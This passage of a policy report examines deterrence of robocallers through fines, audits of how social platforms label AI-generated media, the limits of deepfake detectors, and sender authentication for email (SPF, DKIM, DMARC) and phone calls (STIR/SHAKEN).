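Acting against carriers can also be unfair to them. According to CyberScoop, FCC commissioner Nathan Simington argued that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards", because the FCC had never specified what checks it expected. Commsrisk accuses the FCC of adding to legitimate businesses' duties because it fails to punish criminals. But requiring a carrier to know who uses its network is easier to justify when the carrier has vouched for the caller, as Lingo had.

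### The FCC's proposal to disclose AI voices

In February 2024, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated ones. That August, it proposed requiring callers to say at the start of a call that they were using an AI-generated voice. Callers would also have to mention such calls when asking people for consent to contact them, according to Techdirt's *New FCC Rule Would Make Robocallers Disclose They're Using AI*.

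The rule would probably not have stopped Kramer. Federal law already required recorded calls to identify the caller at the start, and New Hampshire law required recorded political messages to identify the sender and whoever was paying. The fake Biden message complied with neither law, and it gave the local Democrat's number for opting out. Kramer also could not have disclosed the AI voice without spoiling the impersonation.

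The FCC was still working on AI rules when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and Insurance Journal reported signs in 2025 that the agency was moving towards looser regulation. In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to relax the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

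### Why a larger fine may add nothing

The standard model of how offenders weigh gain against expected penalty comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If *Y* is an offender's income including the gain, *F* the fine, *p* the chance of paying it and *U* the satisfaction the offender gets from a given income, the expected value of offending is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

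For somebody who cares only about the average amount of money, this reduces to the earlier rule that offending is profitable when the gain exceeds *p* × *F*. A large fine can therefore make up for a small chance of punishment. Raising the fine also looks cheaper than raising the chance of punishment, because a government can change a number in a law instead of paying for more investigators and courts.

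Steven Shavell showed the limits of this approach in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An offender cannot lose more than the assets *A* that the authorities can seize, as with the spammer who could pay only $20,000 of a $2 million judgment. The expected penalty is therefore *p* times the smaller of *F* and *A*.

Suppose a robocaller expects to earn $60,000 from a campaign, has $200,000 that authorities could seize, and, as in the earlier example, has a 4% chance of paying a fine.

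| Fine | Expected penalty if the robocaller could pay in full | Actual expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| $2 million | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| $100 million | $4 million | $8,000 |

In practice, no fine is large enough to stop the campaign, because the robocaller expects to lose at most $8,000 on average. By Becker's reasoning, a $2 million fine should be enough. To stop the campaign, the authorities would have to raise the chance of payment above 30%, more than seven times its current level.

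Robocallers can also reduce *A* by moving money abroad or running each campaign through a company that owns nothing. The threat of prison does not depend on assets, but prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof, and in Kramer's case they failed to meet it. Some people also break the rules for reasons other than money. Kramer said he was acting on principle, so even a fine he was certain to pay might not have stopped him.

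### Prosecuting the largest senders

If a few large senders make a large share of the calls, authorities could reduce the total noticeably by imprisoning or otherwise stopping them, even if they never caught most robocallers. Abramovich, for example, was responsible for over 96 million calls.

The CAN-SPAM Act, which regulates commercial email in the United States, created five federal crimes and let the FTC, other agencies, states and internet providers bring civil cases. In the law's first two years, they and the Department of Justice brought more than 50 cases, of which the FTC brought 20. The FTC considered the law effective because most legitimate marketers followed it and because prosecutors and internet providers had found it useful against spammers.

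By late 2005, the amount of spam had begun to level off, and less of it was reaching inboxes, which the FTC credited to better filters. But the FTC also reported that spam was becoming more malicious, with some messages carrying malware. About 25 cases a year may have stopped some large senders, but these figures cannot show how much spam the cases prevented.

Complaints about robocalls in fiscal 2025 were well below their 2017 peak, which the FTC attributes to enforcement, such as cases against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software. This is the best evidence here that legal action reduces call volume, but it relies on the agency's own explanation and on complaints, which can also fall because people stop reporting. The cases also targeted intermediaries that many robocallers use, so they do not show that pursuing individual senders works as well.

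Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID fell from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024, while the government was collecting almost none of the FCC's robocall fines. Something other than payment of fines must explain the fall. But complaints to the FCC about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call registry rose from 57,917 in 2023 to 73,028 in 2024.

Large operators can also return after a case ends. According to Commsrisk, authorities had prosecuted the people behind Sumco Panama for the same conduct about a decade before the FCC proposed its $300 million fine.

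## How AI labels are lost between the generator and the viewer

A mark that an AI tool adds to every file avoids the main weakness of fines, because nobody has to find the sender or collect money. But it helps viewers only if it stays in the file until a platform reads it and shows a label. Researchers have tested this since 2025 by uploading AI files to social networks and by looking for AI posts already there. In September 2026, four large platforms labelled 61% of test uploads from popular tools. Of the deepfakes the same researchers found by searching for words such as "war" and "politician", only 33% had a label.

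### One video from the tool to the repost

Suppose a user asks Google's Gemini for a short video of a flooded high street. As the provider, Google must mark the file. A Gemini video that Rijsbosch and colleagues checked in September carried ordinary metadata, a signed C2PA record, the SynthID watermark and a small visible watermark. Some tools add less, such as Luma, whose files had only a visible watermark, which platform software may not look for.

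The user then trims the video in an editing app and adds music. Whether the new file keeps the metadata depends on the app's developer. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that metadata separates easily from the content it describes, so the C2PA record may disappear without anyone trying to hide anything. The watermark is more likely to survive, but the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reports in a review of detection tools that SynthID can fail after heavy processing.

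Next, the user uploads the video, and the platform has to look for a mark. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not directly require them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies nine platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that say they look for embedded signals in uploaded files. A platform that looks for one kind of mark may miss another. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that a platform may also lose the provenance record by converting the upload to its own format.

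A platform that has read the mark still has to show viewers a label. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told the publication Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, where viewers have to click once or twice to find them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of the AI labels they recorded on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible, compared with all of those on TikTok and X.

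Finally, somebody downloads the flood video and posts it on another network. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test files, most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the downloaded files to record that it had labelled them. The European Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels stay on content when users reshare it, but Sekwenz describes this as covering resharing on the same platform. The second network therefore has to work out for itself whether the video is AI-generated, using a file that may have lost most of its marks.

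*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast, posted by a YouTube channel that specialised in AI-generated explosions. The creator disclosed in the description and hashtags that the clip was synthetic, and YouTube showed a notice. Other people then reposted it on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran, and the TikTok copy had no label.

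### The September 2026 audit

For their upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. On 21 September 2026, they posted the files from an empty account on each platform, but posted only the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, they checked which posts each platform had labelled automatically.

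| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share | Tools whose files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | Kling (both files), Luma (video) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | Grok, Kling, OpenAI |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | Luma and OpenAI (both files), Runway, Adobe (image), Kling (image) |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | Adobe, CapCut, Kling and Luma (both files), HappyHorse, Meta |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% | |

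Most of the missed files had marks that the researchers could detect with free tools. Excluding Luma's two files, which had no machine-readable mark, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. TikTok says in its policy that it checks for C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files, which carried valid C2PA records.

The other part of the audit looked at what ordinary users see. At the end of August, the researchers searched the four platforms from fresh accounts and collected 10,722 posts. They used 15 keywords related to risks to elections, public security or fundamental rights, such as "trump", "migrants" and "explosion", and five about AI itself, such as "deepfake". Three researchers then examined a random 500 posts by hand, with at least two judging each post. They counted a post as a deepfake if it imitated a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could, and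 a viewer with little digital experience would take it for real.

They judged that 177 of the 500 posts were at least partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those were deepfakes. Searches for the risk-related keywords found 43 of the deepfakes, 14 of which carried a platform's AI label. Labels were much more common on posts found through the AI keywords, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to use the label.

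The unlabelled posts were widely viewed. The deepfakes for which the researchers had viewing figures had a median of 160,000 views. The sample included fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and fake segments hidden inside longer compilation videos. Two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes had been deleted, three on TikTok and one on Instagram.

The 33% figure includes labels applied by the people who posted the content, so it does not measure automatic detection alone. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had applied roughly 40% of the AI labels in the full dataset. On X and YouTube, the researchers could not reliably tell who had applied the labels.

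The figure is also imprecise. It is based on only 43 deepfakes, so by chance alone the true share could be anywhere from about one in five to nearly one in two, and the samples for individual platforms are even smaller. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that searching by keyword from new accounts does not give platform-wide rates, and that they did not study removal, which platforms also use against deepfakes. They probably also missed the most convincing fakes, since five posts in which they had found no clear sign of AI turned out to have a platform label.

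Comparing the two tests gives a rough estimate of how many deepfakes reach a platform with a readable mark. In the upload test, platforms labelled 65% of marked files. If they read marks equally well on real users' posts, and every label on the 43 deepfakes came from such a mark, about half of the deepfakes arrived with one. The real share would be lower if creators applied some of the labels themselves, and higher if platforms were worse at reading marks when the older posts went up.

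### What changed since 2025

The September results are better than those of most earlier audits. Stanusch and colleagues, who work with the research group AI Forensics, searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain in June 2025 and examined the top 30 results by hand. About half of the AI content on TikTok was labelled, counting hashtags and captions that mentioned AI as well as the platform's own label. On Instagram the share was 23%, based on only 13 AI posts.

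Indicator ran the first large upload test in the autumn of 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best but labelled only 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

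In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%), although its owner, Meta, sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA.

Instagram's 82% in September therefore looks like a large improvement. The choice of tools could explain part of the difference, but Instagram also labelled all five of the September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. By September, TikTok was labelling files from six outside companies. YouTube seems to have got worse at labelling OpenAI files, since it labelled all of them in March but missed the only OpenAI video in September. One file is weak evidence, especially since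 Indicator found that results also depended on the upload device.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives a much lower figure. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain examined widely viewed posts about health, migration, the war in Ukraine and similar subjects on six platforms. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation they found carried a visible label. Many of the unlabelled posts were about health, including videos in which AI avatars posed as doctors.

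| Audit | Date of data | What the researchers checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | AI posts in hashtag searches | About half on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |
| Indicator | Autumn 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Science Feedback | October 2025 | AI-generated misinformation on six platforms | 16.5% |
| Indicator | March 2026 | Over 200 test files on five platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn, Pinterest) |
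| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | 43 deepfakes in risk-related searches | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% |

Upload tests show how well platforms perform under nearly ideal conditions, because a researcher who uploads a file straight from Gemini has not edited it, copied it from another network or tried to disguise it. Posts found in searches reflect whatever has happened to a file since it was generated, but researchers have to recognise the AI content themselves. In both periods with results from both methods, labels were rarer on the harmful content that researchers found than on the files they uploaded. The audits cannot show how much of that difference comes from deliberate evasion and how much from marks lost by accident.

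### Failures that firms can repair

Many of the missing labels had ordinary technical causes. IPTC, the press industry body that maintains a widely used metadata standard, used Indicator's March results to examine which marks each platform had read. Meta's AI tool recorded that an image was AI-generated in a standard IPTC field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not check. OpenAI and Google put the same information in C2PA records, but used different versions of C2PA. Pinterest could read OpenAI's version but not Google's. Instagram appeared to check the IPTC field and ignore C2PA.

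All of these companies had done some of the work, but a label could still fail to appear because the company that made the file and the one that received it used different formats. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the information in both formats, and platforms could also check both. Neither change needs a scientific advance, and Instagram's results suggest that a platform can fix much of the problem within six months.

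Platforms could reduce the loss of marks after upload. TikTok already adds a mark to files that people download from it, and other platforms could do the same. They could also keep the original provenance record when they convert a video, and show every label on the post itself instead of in the description.

Some providers also appear to lack reliable detection tools. In August 2026, just after California's requirement to offer such a tool took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with large AI services. Seven did not appear to have one. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised all of the test images from its own tool. According to the EBU, Reuters had found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after a common edit. Fines are a credible threat to these companies because regulators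 can locate them and they have the money to pay.

When platforms get better at reading marks, they can also apply more false labels. In 2024, Meta labelled photographs "Made with AI" when it found certain metadata from editing software. Photographers complained because some Photoshop tools added that metadata even when AI had barely changed the picture (PetaPixel, *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash*, 2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI info". *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal AI labels on their human-made work.

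In May 2026, YouTube introduced its own detection system. Creators can remove the labels this system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This lets people who filmed a real event remove a mistaken label, but it also lets dishonest creators remove a correct one.

### Evasion and models without marks

Determined users can remove marks, or avoid them by running an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company handles the output.

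A platform that receives an unmarked deepfake has no label to read. Even perfect format checks can't distinguish the deepfake from a video shot on an ordinary phone, which also has no mark. The platform could treat a missing mark as suspicious only if nearly all genuine content carried a provenance record. Susser and colleagues doubt that this is realistic where some of the parties are adversaries.

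Nobody appears to have measured what share of deepfakes comes from models that people run themselves. The upload tests cannot measure it because they use well-known commercial services. The share may also grow if labelling improves, because deceptive users have little reason to switch tools until marks reliably lead to labels.

Suppose half of all deceptive videos reach platforms with a readable mark, and platforms label all of those. The other half would still circulate without a label, and any trust viewers placed in a video because it had no label would mostly benefit people who had deliberately avoided a mark.

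Susser and colleagues propose a different use for watermarks, which is to estimate how common AI-generated content is. This depends less on catching each file. They compare it to testing wastewater, which shows how widespread an infection is without identifying who has it. A music service, for instance, could estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-generated. The estimate would miss content from people who avoid watermarks, but it could still show whether the total is rising. It would not help a viewer judge whether a particular video is fake.

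### Detectors that need no mark

Some software tries to recognise AI content from the content alone. Developers train it on real and generated examples to pick out statistical traces that generators tend to leave. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes this approach as less common than marking. Pinterest uses it alongside metadata. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia released a detector for newsrooms and moderators that scores each frame of a video and then the whole video. Such a detector could in principle catch the output of an open-weight model. The EBU had mixed results when it tried Nvidia's demonstration version.

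Luma's files had no machine-readable marks, and the four platforms labelled only two of the seven uploads, the image on Instagram and the video on YouTube. The sample is very small, but the result is poor given that Luma is a well-known commercial tool and nobody was trying to disguise its output. The visible watermark may even have helped the platforms identify those two uploads.

Stanusch and colleagues considered using automatic detectors in their 2025 audit but judged none reliable enough. Some did fairly well on high-quality images, but social media posts are often blurry and mix real with generated footage. Careful people also find the task difficult. In the later audit, pairs of researchers with a detailed codebook initially agreed in 84% of cases on whether a post was a deepfake.

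A detector can miss a deepfake or raise a false alarm about a genuine video. Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when genuine videos greatly outnumber deepfakes. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 videos, each either a deepfake or genuine, with a detector that catches 90% of deepfakes, which is far better than two out of seven. In the searches for risk-related keywords, about 11% of posts were deepfakes. The share across a whole platform could be much lower, so the table also gives results for 1%.

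| Share of deepfakes | False alarms among genuine videos | Deepfakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5% | 990 | 445 | 69% |
| 11% | 1% | 990 | 89 | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

In the last row, the detector correctly identifies 99% of genuine videos, but more than half of the videos it flags are still genuine. If the platform automatically labelled every flagged video, it would mislabel 9,900 genuine videos in every million it scanned. It could require stronger evidence before flagging a video, but it would then miss more deepfakes.

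Watermark detectors look for a deliberately added pattern, so their developers can often guarantee a very low rate of false alarms. Susser and colleagues explain that detectors that don't use watermarks rely on imperfections in the generator, and developers train each new generator to imitate real content more closely. A detector that did well on last year's models may therefore do worse on this year's. People who want to deceive can also choose tools that detectors handle badly, so a detector's error rate against them is probably higher than its average.

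Detectors can still help when their mistakes do little harm. A platform might use one to choose which popular videos a moderator should check. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes of the moderator's time, but the platform wouldn't mislabel a genuine video. The moderator would also have to decide whether the video was deceptive, because the detector can only estimate whether AI made it.

### Since the end of the grace period

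These audits all took place before 2 December 2026, when the EU's grace period for AI systems already on the market ended. A tool that added no machine-readable mark in September may therefore have been lawful. The upload results could improve now that the marking duty also applies to older systems, but no audit published by 5 December had measured the effect.

On the day the grace period ended, Meta announced a new penalty for unlabelled AI content on Instagram and Facebook. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that realistic AI images, video and audio must now carry a label. When Meta detects a post without one, it limits the post's reach until the creator adds the label or successfully requests a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. Adding the label does not itself reduce how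 widely Meta recommends a post, according to *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (EconoTimes, 2026).

This penalty gives people who earn money from views a reason to label their videos. Meta can cut an account's audience without learning who owns it, going to court or collecting a fine, so it avoids most of the steps at which the FCC's robocall cases failed. A page that depends on recommendations could lose much of its income, probably more than it would lose by labelling its videos.

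The penalty still depends on detection. In September, Instagram did well with files that came straight from popular tools, but a sender faces no penalty if the video has no mark and Meta's own detector misses it. Meta acknowledged in the same announcement that it cannot label every AI-generated image, video or recording.

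## Verifying who sent an email or placed a call

A deceptive sender who leaves off a label or strips a mark looks the same as the many honest people whose posts have neither. Email providers and phone companies have tried the opposite approach, authentication, which the FTC recommended for email in place of the "ADV:" label. Honest senders prove who they are, and the receiving company treats messages without that proof as suspicious, although the proof does not show that a sender is honest.

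Wong (2005), who headed the council behind an early email authentication standard, thought every plan against spam worked in roughly the same way. Senders do something, which he called X, and receivers assume any message without X is spam. X should be easy for honest senders and hard for spammers.

With authentication, a lack of proof of identity counts against the sender, as a lack of proof did against the used-car owner. This works only if the proof is hard to forge and nearly every honest sender can supply it. Email has come much closer to meeting both conditions than phone calls have.

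### One email and three checks

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the From line, while mail servers use the other, the return address, to report failed deliveries. According to *Forward Pass* (2023), forgery became common because email's original design had no way to authenticate either address.

The oldest of the three checks is the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). Northbank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. This list, called an SPF record, is stored in the domain name system, the public directory that computers use to look up internet addresses. When a server delivers the message, Gmail checks whether that server is on the list for the domain in the return address. A domain that never sends email can publish a record that authorises no servers. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12 million domains, found SPF records for 56.5% of them.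 Among domains that had an SPF record but no server for receiving mail, just over half used the record to forbid all sending.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message itself. Northbank's server signs the message with a secret key, and Gmail checks the signature using the matching public key, which it fetches from the domain name system. A valid signature shows that someone with Northbank's secret key signed the message and that the signed parts haven't been altered since.

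Neither check involves the From line, so a fraudster who owns cheapmail.example can publish a server list for it, sign messages with its key and pass both checks while the From line names Northbank. The third standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, closes this gap by requiring the domain in the From line to match a domain that SPF or DKIM has verified. Its current edition (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines two settings for this match. Under "strict", the domains must be identical, while under "relaxed" they only have to belong to the same organisation's main domain, so mail.northbank.example would also match northbank.example.

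| | Northbank's message | Forged From line | Lookalike domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From line | northbank.example | northbank.example | northbank-help.example |
| Domain that SPF and DKIM verify | northbank.example | cheapmail.example | northbank-help.example |
| SPF and DKIM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In its DMARC record, Northbank can ask receivers to do nothing about messages that fail, treat them as spam or reject them (*Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, 2023). Receivers do not have to follow the request, partly because genuine messages can fail too. If the customer's old university account forwards the message to Gmail, SPF will fail because the university's server is not on Northbank's list. The DKIM signature usually remains valid, unless the forwarding server changes the text, as some mailing lists do when they add a footer.

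The last column of the table shows what DMARC cannot do. A fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain owns it, and so can pass every check. Herr and Levine note that the standard does not cover such domains. It also does not cover the display name, so a fraudster can write "Northbank Security" in front of an unrelated address.

### Reputation for each domain

A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the message, which may still be spam. But the receiver knows which domain to hold responsible and can count recipients' complaints against it. Complaints about a message that failed should not hurt the domain's reputation, because somebody else may have sent it.

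Earlier blocklists mostly tracked individual computers' IP addresses. Wong pointed out that there were 4.3 billion possible addresses, that they could be listed only after abuse had begun, and that mistaken entries were hard to correct. A company's domain changes less often than its servers do. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes an early system that identified the sending domain using SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM. The system then calculated each domain's reputation and used it to judge whether new mail was likely to be spam.

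Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show senders to Gmail a quality rating for their domain and the share of their messages that recipients have marked as spam. If a shop sends 5,000 messages a day, five complaints give it a spam rate of 0.1%, and 15 give it a rate of 0.3%.

A spammer whose domain has a bad reputation can abandon it and buy another, so reputation helps only if new domains start with little trust. If a domain costs $10 and a provider delivers 50,000 messages before recognising it as a source of spam, the domain adds 0.02 cents to the cost of each message. If the provider delivers only 500, the domain adds 2 cents. Google advises senders to increase their volume gradually, and it enforces its bulk-sender rules on a faster timetable for domains that have not sent in bulk before.

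### The bulk-sender rules

Email authentication was voluntary for many years, and so few honest senders used it that its absence was weak evidence of spoofing. Many receivers did not check for it either. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested 35 email providers and found that 16 checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC, 15 checked SPF or DKIM but not DMARC, and four checked none of them.

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports that only 30.0% of the clean messages organisations received in January 2020 passed DMARC, compared with 10.4% of phishing messages (fraudulent emails that try to obtain passwords or other sensitive information). A pass was therefore some evidence that a message was clean, but rejecting every message that failed would have blocked 70% of the clean mail.

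Large providers then made authentication a condition of delivery. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began imposing stricter rules on bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as a domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, including messages from its subdomains. A domain that reaches this number once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

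Google requires bulk senders to identify themselves by setting up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and by using a domain in the From line that matches one SPF or DKIM verifies. They must also keep their spam rate below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%, and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. They may choose a DMARC policy of taking no action against messages that fail the check, so they don't have to ask other providers to block forgeries of their domain.

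Yahoo is less specific about who counts as a bulk sender. According to the email service Mailgun, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker told senders that any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself one. This makes it harder for a spammer to stay just under the limit.

Microsoft followed with rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced the rules on 2 April 2025, and they took effect on 5 May. They also apply to domains that send more than about 5,000 messages a day. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, noncompliant mail goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject it if the sender does not fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error message that rejected senders receive. Google began to increase its temporary and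 permanent rejections in November 2025.

Like Meta's limits on unlabelled posts, these penalties avoid most of the steps at which fines fail. Bulk mail that fails the checks is almost certain to be penalised, and the sender loses access to everyone who uses the service. A retailer with a million customers on Gmail has an obvious reason to comply, wherever it is based.

The rules also create work for honest senders. In a Mailgun survey, 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 requirements, although many of them may have sent too little mail for the rules to affect them.

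### What changed after the rules

Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (October 2023) reported that the company's 2022 requirement had reduced the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. A year later, Google released figures on the bulk-sender rules. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* lists 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail sells email authentication services, but the numbers are Google's.

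These figures measure unauthenticated mail, not spam. The number could have fallen because honest companies set up DKIM, because spammers did the same, or because spammers gave up. Recipients benefit directly only if spammers gave up. They benefit indirectly if honest companies set up DKIM, because providers can then treat the remaining unauthenticated mail more strictly.

Coverage now seems high. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from the internet company Cloudflare to show that 89.3% of email passed DMARC between July and September 2026, up from 86.4% in early 2025. But DMARCPulse, which sells DMARC services, cites another Cloudflare analysis in which nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed, many of them legitimate. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from very different samples of mail, so 89% may be too high.

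### Spammers who pass the checks

Wong expected spammers to adapt, writing in 2005, "All senders can authenticate themselves. Spammers will too." His paper includes a chapter of deployment advice for spammers, with headings about publishing SPF records, buying their own domains, reusing expired ones and trying to fool reputation services.

Many senders of unwanted email did authenticate. Cloudflare reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC, and that 30% of the threats involved newly registered domains. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) covers the security company Darktrace's analysis of 17.8 million phishing emails. Cloudflare and Darktrace both sell products meant to catch what authentication misses. Another filter may also have removed forged emails before they reached the companies'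 samples, which would raise the share that passes.

The publication eWeek argued that spammers who adopt authentication help receivers, who can then track them by name. This is true of a spammer who keeps the same domain, but less so of one who uses a new domain for each campaign, unless providers distrust new domains from the start.

Comparing the 2020 sample with the later figures suggests how the meaning of the check has changed.

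| | Ordinary mail passing DMARC | Phishing passing DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 30.0% | 10.4% |
| Later figures (Cloudflare 2026, Darktrace 2024) | 89.3% | 62% |

In 2020, ordinary messages were nearly three times as likely as phishing messages to pass, but phishing messages were only 1.3 times as likely as ordinary ones to fail. In the later figures, those ratios are 1.4 and about 3.5. Failing is now stronger evidence that a message is dishonest, though a pass is weaker evidence that it is honest. The comparison is rough because the later figures come from different companies and periods, and the 89.3% covers all mail, not only clean messages. But one would expect this change after both honest senders and many spammers adopted the system.

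Authentication has therefore made it harder to forge a well-known domain exactly and pushed fraudsters towards lookalike and new domains. None of these sources measures whether fewer people lose money to email fraud.

### One phone call through STIR/SHAKEN

American phone companies authenticate caller ID with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how the system works and proposes ways to repair it.

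Suppose a clinic calls a patient to confirm an appointment. The clinic's phone company assigns the call an attestation level (A, B or C) based on how much it knows about the clinic and about the clinic's right to the number on the caller ID. It then creates a digital token that contains the number, the level and its own name, and signs the token with its secret key. The token travels with the call through any companies in between. The patient's phone company fetches the matching public key, checks the signature and passes the result to software that helps decide whether to connect the call, block it or show a warning such as "Spam likely".

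The originating company signs the token but does not encrypt it, so the contents remain readable. The FCC's text misleadingly describes companies as encrypting and decrypting the information.

To sign calls, a company needs a digital certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions and can revoke a company's authorisation to obtain certificates.

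| Level | Does the originating company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A clinic using a number that the company assigned to it |
| B | Yes | No | A clinic using a number from another company |
| C | No, or not well enough for A or B | No | A call that entered the country through an international gateway |

The levels describe the caller's identity and number, not the purpose of the call. A fraudster who passes the phone company's identity checks and rents a number from it can therefore correctly receive an A.

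### The grades in August 2026

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) are based on calls that hundreds of phone companies received from other companies. TransNexus sells call authentication software to these companies, and comments to the FCC frequently cite its data. In August, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, and 3.2% of all calls were robocalls. Some robocalls, such as automated appointment reminders, are legal, so the robocall rate is only a rough measure of abuse.

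| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls at this level | Robocalls in every 1,000 calls of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2 |

(The published shares for the three levels add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%, so some signed calls are missing from the breakdown.)

The grade is informative on average, since a C-level call was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But a company could not sensibly block calls based on the grade alone. If it blocked every C-level call, more than nine in ten of the blocked calls would not be robocalls. It would also miss the robocalls at level A, which made up about 39% of the robocalls at the three levels because A-level calls are so common.

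TransNexus also looks at the ten companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among the calls they signed. In August, these companies gave 71% of their calls an A and 27% a C, with almost no Bs. Across all companies in the data, 71% of calls given an A, B or C also got an A, so the ten gave the top grade about as often as companies overall.

TransNexus had earlier put the share at 89.4% for the ten most prolific companies, according to a comment to the FCC. The fall to 71% could mean that these companies have become more careful, but the list may have changed, and the August data also show a jump in their C-level calls, 69% of which were robocalls.

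### Why the worst companies give high grades

The company that originates a call grades the caller, who is also its paying customer. The caller identity firm Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A large carrier gains little from one robocaller compared with the trouble that false grades could cause with regulators and other carriers. But a small company that depends on robocallers would lose much of its income if honest grades drove them to another carrier.

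In 2005, Wong offered a crude test for this problem, based on who pays. A service provides reputation if receivers pay it for opinions about senders, and accreditation if senders pay it to appear on a list. Attestation is closer to accreditation, and the company that attests also sells its main service to the sender.

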